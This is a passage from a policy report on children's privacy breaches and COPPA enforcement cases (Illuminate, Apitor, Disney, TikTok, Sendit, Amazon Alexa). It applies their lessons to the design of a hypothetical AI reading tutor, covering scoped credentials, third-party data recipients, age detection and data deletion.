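Standing credentials, meaning logins or keys that work until someone cancels them, played a part in the Illuminate and PowerSchool breaches. Each attacker had a login that the system accepted as genuine, so neither had to defeat the software's defenses. The Canvas attackers instead exploited a flaw in the product, so canceling old keys would not have stopped them.

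Illuminate is also the clearest case of a company keeping data it did not need. Deleting former clients' records would have protected pupils who had left school years earlier, though it would not have prevented the break-in. The other two breaches offer thinner evidence of unnecessary retention, but the private messages in Canvas show that a system can accumulate much more than names and grades. An AI tutor's transcripts are closer to those messages than to a table of test scores, because children write whatever occurs to them.

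Weak monitoring let Illuminate's attackers work for 13 days. The attackers in the Canvas case announced themselves. Instructure said it had contained the incident, but that assurance held for less than a week. A company that does not know how intruders got in, or what they did, cannot be sure they have gone.

PowerSchool's support tool shows the danger of trusted integrations, which are connections that one system accepts from another with little checking. Even if a district guarded its own logins well, the vendor's tool provided a separate way in. An AI agent depends on several integrations, one for each of its tools. Canvas had a related weakness, since a problem with free accounts exposed the data of institutions that paid for the service. Illuminate's breach did not depend on an integration.

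### The reading tutor's keys

Suppose the district has 20,000 pupils and the tutor needs only their reading levels. The simplest design gives the tutor one key to the whole records database. The vendor stores the key on its servers, every session shares it, and the vendor's software adds the current pupil's number to each request. The database does not check which pupil is using the tutor, so anyone who steals the key can bypass the vendor's software and request every record.

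A safer design moves the limit into the key itself:

1. The pupil signs in through the district's login system.
2. That system issues a temporary key that names her, allows the tutor to read only her reading level, and expires after 45 minutes.
3. The software that carries out tool calls attaches the key to the request, so the model never sees it.
4. The database checks the key and refuses requests for any other pupil or any other information.

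| If a thief steals the key | One key for the whole database | One key per pupil and session |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils exposed | 20,000 | 1 |
| Information exposed | Everything the key can read, perhaps including disabilities and home addresses | Reading level |
| Time available to the thief | Until someone cancels the key | 45 minutes at most |
| If the vendor forgets about the key | It can work for years, as Illuminate's did | It expires anyway |

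The temporary key also limits the agent. If the agent tries to retrieve another child's record, because of a model error or prompt injection, the database rejects the request. With the single key, only the vendor's software can block the request, so it has to check every one correctly.

The second step of the design is weak if the vendor holds a master key that can order a temporary key for any pupil, because a thief who stole the master key could reach all 20,000 records. The district's system should therefore issue a key only after the pupil has signed in. Even then, an intruder who stays inside the vendor's servers can copy each key as it arrives. If 3,000 different pupils used the tutor over 13 days, the intruder could collect all of their reading levels. That would be a serious breach, though far smaller than the theft of the whole database.

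A task that needs more than one pupil's data, such as a weekly report on a class of 25, requires a separate key limited to that class and that report. Older record systems may offer each vendor only one key with broad access. In that case the district can keep the key itself and run a small gateway program that accepts narrow requests from the tutor and returns only the answers. The gateway needs careful protection, but the vendor's staff and servers never hold the key.

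The district can also use the tutor's predictable behavior to detect theft. Suppose pupils hold 3,000 sessions a day, with one lookup each. The district could stop the tutor's access at 4,000 lookups a day and forbid bulk copying. A thief with the single key would then get about 1,000 records a day, need 20 days to copy the database, and set off an alarm on the first day. The alarm has to reach someone who will act on it, and Illuminate's 44 warnings did not.

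Agents also create a new way to repeat Illuminate's mistake of writing keys into source code. A developer might put a key in the agent's instructions so the model can log in to a tool, and the key would then reach the model provider and the logs with the rest of the context. The vendor should store keys only in the software that runs the tool calls.

Canceling an agent's keys requires a different routine from canceling an employee's. California requires Illuminate to compare its accounts regularly with lists of people who have left, but a retired version of the tutor will never appear on such a list. Each of the agent's keys therefore needs an expiry date and a named employee responsible for it. When a trial with a district ends, that employee should cancel the keys the same day and arrange to have the pupils' data deleted.

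Temporary keys protect the district's database, but the vendor's databases still hold transcripts and notes about every pupil who has used the tutor. The attackers who breached Illuminate took backups of this kind of vendor data. The vendor should keep its backups apart from its live data and encrypt both. Encryption gives little protection if a stolen administrator key can also decrypt the files, so the vendor should control access to the decryption keys separately.

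After a theft, the vendor would also have to tell the district which families to warn. Illuminate took until 2023 to finish identifying them, even though its records were mostly in databases. A tutor's notes are free text, and a note about one pupil may mention her mother's illness or a classmate's name. Early deletion leaves less to search and less to steal. If the vendor deletes transcripts and their backups after 30 days, a thief who copies everything gets a month of conversations, while Illuminate's attackers got some records almost ten years old.

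## Apitor and Disney: children's data passed to other companies

A vendor that secures its own databases well can still lose control of a child's data by letting another company collect it. On 2 September 2025 the U.S. government filed separate COPPA cases over this against Disney and the toy maker Apitor. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as Edmodo had.

### Apitor: a component inside the app

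Apitor, a company in Shenzhen, China, sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. A child needs its free app to control a robot remotely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the Android version asked for access to the phone's location and presented this as a condition of connecting to the toy by Bluetooth, so a child who refused could not use the robot.

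Apitor had built a software development kit called JPush into the app. Developers use such kits to add functions such as notifications without writing the code. JPush's maker, the Chinese company Jiguang, states in its privacy policy that its kits collect location data when users enable location access. The policy also lets Jiguang use the data for advertising and share it with others. Once a child had granted access, the app sent the child's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. The government believed this had probably happened to thousands of children.

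Apitor's privacy policy promised to comply with COPPA, and the government cited that promise as evidence that Apitor knew about the COPPA Rule. The policy listed the usage data the app collected from children but did not mention that another company received the children's location. Apitor never asked parents for consent.

The government did not say that Apitor received the location data itself. It did not have to, because the Rule makes an operator responsible for data that its service providers collect for it, and for data that another company collects directly from users if the operator benefits from allowing it. When the FTC adopted this position in 2013, it reasoned that parents should not have to work out which companies are behind a children's site.

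The settlement set a $500,000 penalty and suspended it because Apitor could not pay. Apitor had 60 days to delete the Android users' data, unless it had given notice and obtained parental consent. Within the same period, it had to report under oath what it had kept and why. It must also get consent before any future collection, delete a child's data when a parent asks, and keep data no longer than necessary.

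The FTC announced that Apitor would have to ensure that any third-party software it uses complies with COPPA. The order that the U.S. Department of Justice filed with the court has no separate clause on this, so the duty comes from its general ban on violating the COPPA Rule. The order therefore gives other companies no procedure for vetting components. In Apitor's case, reading Jiguang's published policy would have revealed the problem.

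### Disney: a label on a video

YouTube settled a COPPA case with the FTC in 2019. Since then it has required creators to say whether their videos are "Made for Kids". On videos with that label, YouTube collects no personal information from viewers, shows no personalized advertising and turns off comments. Creators can label each video or set a default for a whole channel.

According to the FTC, Disney labeled its YouTube videos by channel and uploaded many children's videos to channels marked as not made for kids. The videos got the wrong label, so YouTube collected data from the children watching them and used it for targeted advertising. Some of the videos featured characters and music from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, but Disney kept labeling by channel.

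Disney received a share of YouTube's advertising revenue and sold advertisements on its videos directly. It therefore benefited from YouTube's data collection, which made it responsible under the same part of the Rule as Apitor. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC's chairman wrote that Disney's videos received more than a billion American views in three months of 2020 (Ferguson, 2025). That figure covers all of Disney's YouTube videos, so the mislabeled ones would have fewer views. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Disney replied that the settlement concerned only some of its YouTube content and none of its own platforms.

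The *Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California imposed a $10 million penalty on Disney. The government announced the court's approval on 30 December 2025, according to Subscription Insider. Within 180 days of the order, Disney had to start a program to review every video it publishes on YouTube and label the children's videos correctly. It must run the program for ten years, put a qualified employee in charge, train the staff who publish videos, and assess each year whether the program works.

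Disney can end the program early if YouTube abolishes the labels. It can also do so if YouTube introduces age assurance, meaning measures that determine the age, age range or age category of every user, and either restricts the collection of children's data or enables Disney to restrict it. Ferguson wrote that Disney would also have to use the technology, but the order does not contain that condition. Disney would still have to comply with COPPA.

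The order gives Disney a reason to want age assurance on YouTube, since it would save the company years of reviewing videos. The incentive is weak because only YouTube can introduce the technology, and the order does not bind YouTube. The FTC has since removed one obstacle to age assurance. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency said on 25 February 2026 that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect data without parental consent solely to determine a user's age.

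### When a disclosure needs separate consent

Neither case depended on the new requirement of separate consent for disclosure, because companies did not have to meet it until April 2026. Under the amended Rule, an operator has to sort the companies that receive a child's data into three groups:

| Recipient | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| A company that only supports the service's internal operations | No separate consent, because the company is not a third party |
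| A third party whose access is integral to the service | Identify it in the notices; the parent's general consent is enough |
| Any other third party | Identify it in the notices and get separate consent |

The direct notice to a parent can identify third parties by name or by category, but the online notice must give both names and categories. Categories must be "meaningful and specific", and a third party that uses the data for a purpose missing from the notice violates the Rule. Separate consent requires the parent to take an action distinct from agreeing to collection and use. The operator may not deny a child access because her parent refuses this consent.

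When the FTC published the amendments, it agreed with commenters that a disclosure is integral if it is "necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for". It also said that disclosures in exchange for payment, for advertising or for training AI are not integral. The OpenAI lawsuits concern disclosures for training AI. The FTC put neither explanation in the text of the Rule, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the FTC has not defined the term. A coalition of state attorneys general had proposed defining it as the minimum disclosure that a parent would reasonably expect. A large video game developer had opposed any definition, arguing that it would be either too narrow or no clearer than the word itself.

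The FTC's test does not settle whose request counts when a district buys the reading tutor, a teacher assigns it and a child uses it. It also does not settle how to treat an optional feature, such as a web search that a pupil may request but the tutor can work without.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* explains that the written assurances operators must get from recipients cover only security. Jiguang could have promised to keep children's locations secure and still used them for advertising, so a vendor also needs a contract that limits what each recipient may do with the data.

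### Whether a new recipient requires fresh consent

An operator that adds a recipient must ask parents for consent again only if the addition is a material change. In a footnote to the amendments, the FTC said it was "not likely" to count a new third party as a material change if the operator had already disclosed that category of recipient. It also repeated an older principle that adding a recipient with different information practices requires new consent. If the tutor's vendor replaced one search company with another on the same terms, it would probably not need to ask again, but it would if the new company sold its search records.

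The footnote does not bind the FTC. Ferguson (2025) dismissed such statements as "unenforceable predictions" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, written before he became chairman. He worried that operators would stay with their existing suppliers to avoid asking parents again. He cited research on a school survey in which 23% to 45% of parents did not respond even after repeated requests for consent.

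Ferguson wanted the Rule to require new consent only when a new recipient, or the number of new recipients, would make a reasonable parent think the child's data was at materially greater risk. He also suggested notifying every parent of every change, so that those who objected could withdraw. The law firm McDermott expects the FTC could reconsider the requirement, but in mid-August 2026 the source note in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* listed no amendment after April 2025.

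### Four calls in one session

Suppose the pupil reads a page aloud and then asks for a story about horses. The tutor looks up her reading level, transcribes her reading with a speech service, searches the web, and calls the model provider throughout. The table shows where her data goes. The last column is an inference from the FTC's explanation, since neither the FTC nor a court has applied the test to an AI agent.

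| Call | What leaves the vendor | Who receives it | Plausibly integral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| District record | Her pupil number and a request for her reading level | The district, which already has the number | Yes |
| Model provider | The whole context, including her words and her reading level | The company that runs the model | Yes, to produce an answer; no, to train models |
| Web search | Whatever words the model writes | A search company | The subject of the story, yes; her name, school or disability, no |
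| Speech service | A recording of her voice | The company that transcribes it | Yes, to transcribe it; no, to improve the company's products |

The integral test does not apply to the model provider and the speech service if they count as support for internal operations. Ferguson warned that the definition of internal operations is narrow and may not cover every legitimate supplier. A cautious vendor would therefore name both companies in its notices and keep a record of why the tutor cannot work without them.

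The search call is the hardest to classify because its content changes each time. If the vendor's server sends "easy stories about horses" with no identifier, the search company probably receives no personal information. If the model adds the pupil's name and school, the same tool discloses unnecessary personal information, so approving the tool once is not enough. The vendor could have its own software build each query from a subject and a reading level, so that the model never writes the query.

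Data can also leave without appearing in any of these calls. If the tutor opens a story on another website inside the app, the pupil's tablet connects to that site, which may collect the tablet's identifiers directly. JPush and YouTube collected children's data in this way. The vendor can prevent this by fetching the page on its own server and showing the pupil only the text. The vendor should also test what the app itself sends, since a speech service supplied as a software kit could secretly collect data, as the kit in Apitor's app did.

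### Why the list of recipients goes out of date

In a conventional app, a developer connects each feature to a known company, so the vendor can list the recipients before launch. An agent chooses its tools during the session. Suppose the vendor gives the tutor 12 tools, and each tool's supplier passes requests to two more companies that may use the data for their own purposes. Counting the suppliers, up to 36 companies could receive a pupil's words, but a session that uses four of the tools would send them to at most 12. A notice naming all 36 would be accurate, but the pupil's mother would learn little from it about where her daughter's words had gone.

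Some agents can also search a directory for new tools and connect to them without a developer's involvement. The vendor then cannot name the recipient or get its written assurances before the agent sends it data. The FTC's footnote would not help, because it covers only additions to a category the operator has already disclosed, and "online tools" is not a specific category.

The vendor can solve much of this with the list of tools that each district authorizes. Each entry should also give the tool's purpose, the data it may receive, the company behind it and the date of that company's written assurances. If the vendor generates its online notice from the same list and its software blocks every other tool, the tutor cannot call a tool that the notice omits.

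A supplier can still change the companies it relies on, so the vendor's contracts should require suppliers to announce such changes in advance. The vendor can also monitor where its app and servers send data, which would have revealed the traffic to JPush. Monitoring cannot show what a supplier does with the data after receiving it, so the contract has to cover that.

Separate consent can also interrupt a lesson. The FTC lets an operator wait to ask for it until a child first tries to use the feature that shares her data, but a pupil in class may not get her mother's reply until that evening. The tutor needs a way to continue without the web search, for example by offering a horse story from the vendor's own collection. If that works well, the vendor will find it harder to argue that web search is integral to the service.

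### How the pupil's status as a child gets lost

YouTube had safeguards for children, but they worked only when Disney's label was right. The tutor's suppliers may have similar safeguards, and the information that the user is a child can disappear before it reaches them:

1. The district's login system tells the vendor that the pupil is ten.
2. The tutor asks a second agent to find "short stories about horses, third-grade reading level".
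3. The second agent calls a search tool whose request form has no field for the user's age.
4. The search company treats the request as an adult's, stores it for advertising and returns unfiltered results.

No system in this sequence malfunctioned. The second agent might reasonably assume that a teacher had sent the request. Account settings can cause the same failure. If the vendor also sells a literacy course for adults and uses one search account for both products, every pupil's query runs under the adult settings, much as Disney's videos inherited their channel's label.

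The vendor can prevent this by having its software, rather than the model, attach a marker to every call made for a pupil. The marker needs to show only that the user is under 13, since her name or birthdate would disclose more. If a request arrives without a marker, the software should assume the user is a child. A marker attached to the pupil's session applies whichever tool the agent picks, just as age assurance on YouTube would protect a child however Disney had labeled a video. The vendor should also keep separate supplier accounts for its children's products.

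A marker helps only if the supplier acts on it, and some suppliers may not want one because accepting it could give them COPPA duties of their own. The Rule treats a company as running a children's service if it knowingly collects personal information directly from the users of one. If the data comes from the vendor's server, the supplier could argue that it collects nothing directly from the child, leaving the vendor as the easier company for the FTC to pursue. Before the first call, the vendor should therefore get the supplier to agree in writing on what it will do when it receives the marker, such as storing nothing and filtering the results.

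## TikTok and Sendit: knowing that a user is a child

The marker on the reading tutor's calls works because the district tells the vendor that the pupil is ten. A general-audience app has no such source, so it learns ages from what users type, what other people report, or guesses based on behavior. COPPA's duties apply to such an app only when its operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13, and the TikTok and Sendit cases show what the government thinks counts as actual knowledge.

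### Child-directed services and actual knowledge

The operator of a child-directed service must treat its users as children, whatever ages they give. Under the Rule, a mixed-audience service, which attracts children but not as its primary audience, may instead ask every user's age and apply COPPA only to those who answer under 13. It must ask before it collects anything else, and it may not steer users towards an older answer.

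A general-audience operator does not have to ask users their age. When the FTC issued the Rule in 1999, it explained that an operator gains actual knowledge if it learns a child's age or grade from the child's registration or from a concerned parent. It can also gain that knowledge from the answer to a question such as "what type of school do you go to?" Under later FTC guidance, an operator may have actual knowledge when a child announces her age in a post and a responsible employee sees the post or someone alerts the company to it.

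Sendit is an app that lets people invite anonymous messages from their followers on networks such as Snapchat and Instagram. In September 2025 the government sued its maker, Iconic Hearts, and the company's chief executive. The government alleged that more than 116,000 users had given an age under 13, that parents had complained about children using the app, and that the company marketed it to the youngest users. It alleged that Sendit still collected phone numbers, birthdates, photos and social media usernames without telling parents or getting their consent. It also accused the company of sending users fake anonymous messages and selling subscriptions that falsely promised to reveal the senders.

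The ages are the strongest evidence of actual knowledge, because the children supplied them and Iconic Hearts held them. A parent's complaint gives the company knowledge about one child. The marketing suggests that the service was directed to children. If it was, Iconic Hearts could not defend itself by saying that it did not know a given user's age.

### How children got past TikTok's age gate

TikTok had already settled one COPPA case. In February 2019 the government sued Musical.ly, a video app that the Chinese company ByteDance had bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok. The court entered a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, that March. It required Musical.ly to pay $5.7 million, obey the COPPA Rule, destroy the data of users under 13, keep records of its compliance, and remove the accounts of users whose age it could not identify by May 2019.

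In August 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice sued TikTok and ByteDance, alleging that they had broken both the law and the decree. Since March 2019 TikTok had asked new users for a birthdate. A child who typed an age under 13 got an account in Kids Mode, where she could watch videos but could not post them or send messages. The government alleged that children could avoid Kids Mode in two ways:

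- Until at least late 2020, a child who had given her real birthdate could start again and type an older one.
- Until at least May 2022, a child could sign up with a Google or Instagram login and skip the birthdate question. Google allowed children under 13 to hold accounts with a parent's consent, and Instagram did not ask new users for their age until at least December 2019.

TikTok labeled the accounts opened with those logins "age unknown", and their number grew to millions. The decree had ordered the company to remove accounts if it could not identify the user's age, but the sign-up process was creating more of them. Employees were calling it a "loophole" by early 2021, more than a year before TikTok closed it. IAPP concluded that an age gate should give each user one attempt and that users should not be able to avoid it by logging in through another company.

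According to the government, even children who gave their true age and used Kids Mode lost control of their data. TikTok collected device identifiers and dozens of other kinds of data from them without telling their parents. Until at least mid-2020, it shared some of this data with Facebook and a marketing company, partly to draw back children who had stopped using the app. It also required children to enter an email address to report a problem, and kept the addresses from more than 300,000 reports.

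### What TikTok learned after sign-up

A parent who found her child on the regular app could ask TikTok to delete the account. Staff would look for an explicit admission in the profile, such as "I am in first grade". If they found none, TikTok asked the parent to sign a second form under penalty of perjury, and left the account open if she did not. In a 2018 exchange quoted by the FTC, the executive responsible for child safety told TikTok's chief executive that in such cases "we have actual knowledge of underage user[s] and took no action!"

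TikTok had some reason to ask for proof, since a stranger could pose as a parent to get someone's account deleted, and COPPA requires operators to check who is asking. But according to the complaint, TikTok demanded the form even from parents who had already supplied everything on it, and kept collecting the child's data while it waited. The government checked about 1,700 children's accounts that had drawn complaints and deletion requests between March 2019 and December 2020, and found that about 500 were still active in November 2021.

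TikTok's staff also found children on the platform. Software searched profiles for phrases such as "4th grade" and "9 years old" and sent matches to moderators, who at times spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account. Other moderators, who reviewed reported videos, could label a user as apparently under 13 but could not remove the account. Until at least October 2022, their labels did not reach the team that could remove accounts, and the government alleged that this failure affected millions of accounts. Some accounts that moderators had marked for deletion also stayed up.

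TikTok also estimated its users' ages. Ifrah Law notes an internal "grade level" rating that inferred a user's relative age from behavior in the app. In 2020 the number of Americans TikTok classified as 14 or younger exceeded the Census Bureau's count of all 13- and 14-year-olds in the country by millions. A total like this shows that many children used the app but does not identify any of them, so it is weaker evidence of actual knowledge than a parent's letter or a moderator's label.

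### The $400 million settlement and the decree that survived it

The Department of Justice announced on 21 August 2026 that TikTok would settle the case before trial, paying $300 million immediately and another $100 million if a court ended the 2019 decree (*Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance*, 2026). The department said the claims were "allegations only". MLex (2026) reported that the settlement requires no changes in TikTok's conduct, and that in 2024 TikTok had offered $1 billion and changes to its treatment of young users.

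On the same day, the government asked the court to end the decree, with TikTok's consent. PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026) describes the argument for ending it. The decree arose from the conduct of a Chinese-owned company, but an American-controlled joint venture formed in January 2026 now runs the app in the United States. TikTok had also rebuilt its age checks. Every new user has to enter a birthdate, and in 2023 and 2024 TikTok asked existing users for any missing birthdates, banning those who did not respond or who gave an age under 13. COPPA would still apply without the decree.

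Ending the decree would still have removed some of TikTok's duties. While it stands, a COPPA violation can put TikTok in contempt of court, and without it the government would have to bring a new case. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* (2026) lists the terms in the version the parties proposed in 2019. Until March 2029, TikTok must keep records of complaints and copies of the screens through which it collects children's data. The ban on violating the COPPA Rule has no end date. The records matter because the government said in 2024 that poor record-keeping had made it hard to count TikTok's violations. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, objected to the loss of this oversight.

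On 18 September 2026, Judge George Wu tentatively refused the request to end TikTok's consent decree. He wrote that without more detail he could not determine that the settlement "constitutes a durable remedy", or that ending the decree suited the change in circumstances (Shepardson, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, 2026). He also found that neither side had shown the decree's obligations to be unnecessary (Constantin, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, 2026). At the hearing on 21 September, he said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*).

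Shepardson and Law360 both report that Wu refused to end the decree, which leaves the $300 million payment in place and the remaining $100 million not yet due. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that Wu had rejected the whole $400 million deal, but the terms do not support that reading, because only the last $100 million depends on the decree ending. Since Wu objected to a lack of information, the parties could presumably try again with more evidence.

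Such evidence might include data on how well TikTok's age checks work. A TikTok employee said in a sworn court declaration that AI scans biographies, captions and direct messages for signs that a user is under 13, and people then review the flagged accounts in two stages. TikTok removes tens of thousands of suspected children's accounts this way. But PPC Land points out that the company did not say how many of those bans were correct or how many children remained.

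### The FTC's 2026 policy statement

Checking ages more strictly creates a legal problem. A photo of a child's face is personal information under COPPA, so an operator that scans faces to find the children among its users may break the law with the first child it scans. The FTC's promise of February 2026 not to bring COPPA cases over age checks, which it made in a policy statement, has six conditions:

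1. The operator uses the data only to determine age.
2. It keeps the data no longer than that purpose requires and then deletes it promptly.
3. It shares the data only with companies that it has reason to believe can protect it, and gets written assurances from them.
4. It tells parents and children clearly what it collects for the check.
5. It protects the data with reasonable security.
6. It takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

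The statement does not cover services aimed primarily at children, which have to treat users as children anyway. It is one agency's promise about enforcement, and the agency can withdraw it. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA. An operator whose check shows that a user is ten now has actual knowledge, and must still get a parent's consent or stop collecting her data. The sixth condition sets no accuracy threshold, so each operator has to judge what "reasonably accurate" means for its own method.

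### Four ways to check an age

No single error rate covers the four main methods, because they fail in different ways and testers measure them differently.

| Method | Extra data it needs | Evidence on errors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed birthdate | A date | In a 2022 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult age on it | Children lie |
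| Identity document | An image of the document, often with a photo of the user | Software can read the date reliably, but no general figure covers borrowed documents | Many children and some adults have no document; a child can use a parent's |
| Face estimate | A photo or short video of the face | In 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST, the best software was off by about three years on average on visa photos | Looks vary widely near the age limit |
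| Prediction from behavior | Messages, viewing history, times of use | TikTok gave the court no error figures | Some adults behave like children, and the reverse |

The face-estimate figure is an average over people of all ages, and the software has probably improved since 2024. Even a smaller average error would matter at 13, because a ten-year-old could pass by looking three years older. Services that sell alcohol can leave a wide margin by asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID. If a service with a minimum age of 13 asked everyone who looked under 16, it would mostly be asking teenagers, many of whom have no ID.

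Identity documents carry the largest risk if stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age. The FTC's condition on prompt deletion addresses that risk.

Predicting age from behavior requires the operator to analyze everyone's private messages to find a minority of children, although it seems to need no new data because the operator already holds the messages and viewing history. It also gives the operator a reason to keep histories longer, because a longer history makes a better prediction. Several states' lawsuits against OpenAI also dispute ChatGPT's age ratings and age checks.

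### What a good predictor gets wrong

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 13. Its predictor flags 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the other users.

| | Under 13 | 13 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a child | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

One in three flagged users is not a child, even though the predictor wrongly flags only 5% of older users, because older users outnumber children nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were under 13, the same predictor would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 older users, so about 85% of the flags would be mistakes. To judge a predictor, an operator therefore needs an estimate of how many children use the service as well as the predictor's accuracy.

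TikTok had more than 170 million American users in 2024. If the proportions in the table held for them, a predictor would miss about 1.7 million children and wrongly flag more than 7 million other users as children.

The operator then has to decide what to do with the flagged users. If it demands an identity document from all 135, the 45 who are old enough have to hand one over or lose their accounts. If it moves all 135 to a version of the app that collects little data, those 45 lose some features but don't have to hand over any new data, and they can choose to prove their age. The second option does less harm when the predictor is wrong. Neither option finds the 10 children the predictor missed, so the operator still needs a quick way for parents to report them.

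A flag alone probably falls short of actual knowledge, since only two in three flags are correct here. Once a moderator confirms a flag, the operator is in much the same position as TikTok when its staff labeled accounts as belonging to children. It is less clear whether an operator that receives flags and never reviews them has actual knowledge. It has not confirmed any user's age, but it would have to explain to a court why it built a system to find children and then ignored the results.

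### What an agent knows when a child mentions third grade

The reading tutor's vendor already knows that its pupils are children. Suppose it also sells a literacy course for adults, taught by a similar agent. An eight-year-old girl opens an account with a false birthdate and tells the agent that she is in third grade and likes horses. The agent saves both facts in a note and from then on chooses easy stories about horses.

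The vendor could argue that it does not know the user is a child, because no employee has read the conversation. FTC guidance refers to a responsible person seeing a post or someone alerting the company, and COPPA does not require a general-audience operator to search its records for children. On this view, the note is like an unread message in a forum.

The government would have a good answer. The FTC said in 1999 that learning a child's grade from her registration gives actual knowledge, and a note in the vendor's database is not very different from a grade typed into a form. The vendor's software also picked out the remark, stored it as a fact about the user and used it to choose the child's lessons, so the vendor would have trouble arguing that it never learned the fact.

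No court has decided this question. The table's ranking of the vendor's position at each stage is inferred from the FTC's explanations and the TikTok complaint.

| What has happened | Case for actual knowledge |
|---|---|
| The remark is in a transcript that nobody has read | Weak |
| The agent has stored it in memory | Arguable |
| The agent uses it to choose her lessons | Stronger |
| Software flags the account and an employee confirms it | Strong |
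| Her mother writes to the vendor | Strong |

Remarks about school are also ambiguous. An adult learner might mention a daughter in third grade, or say that he left school after third grade, and a keyword search of the kind TikTok used would flag both. A language model can usually tell such remarks from a child's, though it will sometimes be wrong. If the remark seems to come from a child, the agent can ask the user's age neutrally. It should not explain that the course is only for older people, because that tells the child which answer to give.

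The agent should not be the one to decide what follows from the answer, since a child could talk it round. The software around the model can handle this step:

1. The agent reports a possible child to the software.
2. The software immediately stops writing to memory and blocks any tool that would send her words to another company.
3. If she answers that she is under 13, the software closes the regular account and ignores any older age she gives later.
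4. The vendor then gets her parent's consent or deletes the data it has collected, including the note about horses.
5. If she gives an adult age that contradicts her earlier remarks, an employee reviews the account.

The report in the first step has to reach software or staff with the power to act on it, and for years the labels from TikTok's moderators did not. The vendor should also count how often the employee overturns the agent's suspicion, so that it has the kind of error figures TikTok did not give the court.

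To avoid being accused of knowing that a user is a child, a vendor might switch off the agent's memory or instruct the agent never to record a user's age or grade. Switching off memory would improve privacy, because the vendor would hold less data about every user. If the agent only stopped recording age and grade, the vendor would still collect the girl's conversations but would lose the one fact that could lead it to ask her mother.

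## Amazon Alexa: keeping and deleting what a child has said

An operator that knows its user is a child must also decide how long to keep what the child says. The closest enforcement precedent for an AI agent's memory is the government's 2023 case over Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, because Amazon stored what children said at home and linked it to a profile of each child.

In May 2018 Amazon launched an Echo speaker for children and a service offering stories, games and jokes. A parent set up a profile with the child's name, birthdate and gender, and more than 800,000 children under 13 had one, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). When a child said "Alexa" and asked for something, Amazon saved the request as a sound recording and a written transcript. A feature called "Remember This", later renamed "Notes",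 saved whatever a child told Alexa to remember.

### Recordings kept by default

Amazon kept the recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless someone deleted them, so it held data about thousands of children who no longer used their profiles. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months. Indefinite storage remained the default.

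Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer the child, in case parents wanted to listen to them later, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. The government replied that answering a child takes a few seconds and argued that the other two purposes did not require keeping recordings forever, but it did not say how long would have been reasonable.

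### Deletions that left copies behind

Amazon told parents they could delete their children's recordings at any time. Until mid-2019, however, it deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in other data stores and continued using them to improve its products. Parents could not have known, because the play button and the text both disappeared from their screens.

Amazon made a similar mistake with the location data of people who used the Alexa app. It kept some of the data in secondary storage that users' deletion requests did not reach, and its employees regularly used that data to improve Alexa. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and marked it as corrected that October. In April 2019 it found that the problem remained, and it acted that September. It then found further deletion errors five times, the last in early 2022. These charges concerned app users in general, and the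 government brought them under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices instead of COPPA.

The location errors are the more useful warning for anyone building an agent. Keeping the transcripts was a practice Amazon could change once it decided to. But Amazon, one of the world's largest technology companies, knew its process for deleting location data was faulty and still took about four years to find all the errors it reported.

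### What the settlement required

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid $25 million. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), entered on 19 July 2023, sets these main duties:

- Amazon must identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's data within 90 days. It may keep the data if the parent asks it to or the child starts using the profile again.
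- When a parent requests deletion, Amazon must delete all the personal information Alexa collected from the child.
- Amazon may not use deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models, derived data and inferences.
- Amazon must publish its purposes for keeping voice data and the ways to delete it.
- A vice president must certify compliance every year for ten years.

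The order also covers any comparable service that replaces Alexa under another name, so Amazon could not avoid these duties by replacing Alexa with an AI agent.

For active profiles, the order lets parents' settings determine how long recordings are kept. Amazon could therefore store years of recordings of a child who speaks to Alexa every month if her parents never change the default. The order's 20-year privacy program covers only location data, although the COPPA charge concerned children's voices.

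The limits on training are also narrower than the FTC's public statements suggested. When the FTC announced the case, its head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms." But under the order, Amazon may keep using any data product it created before it processed a deletion. If Amazon trained a speech model on a child's recordings in 2019 and her mother asked for deletion in 2024, Amazon would have to delete the recordings but could keep the model. Edmodo, by contrast, had to destroy models built from data it had collected without valid consent. The lawsuits against OpenAI raise the harder question of what to do about children's words that a model has already been trained on.

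### How far the case applies to an agent's memory

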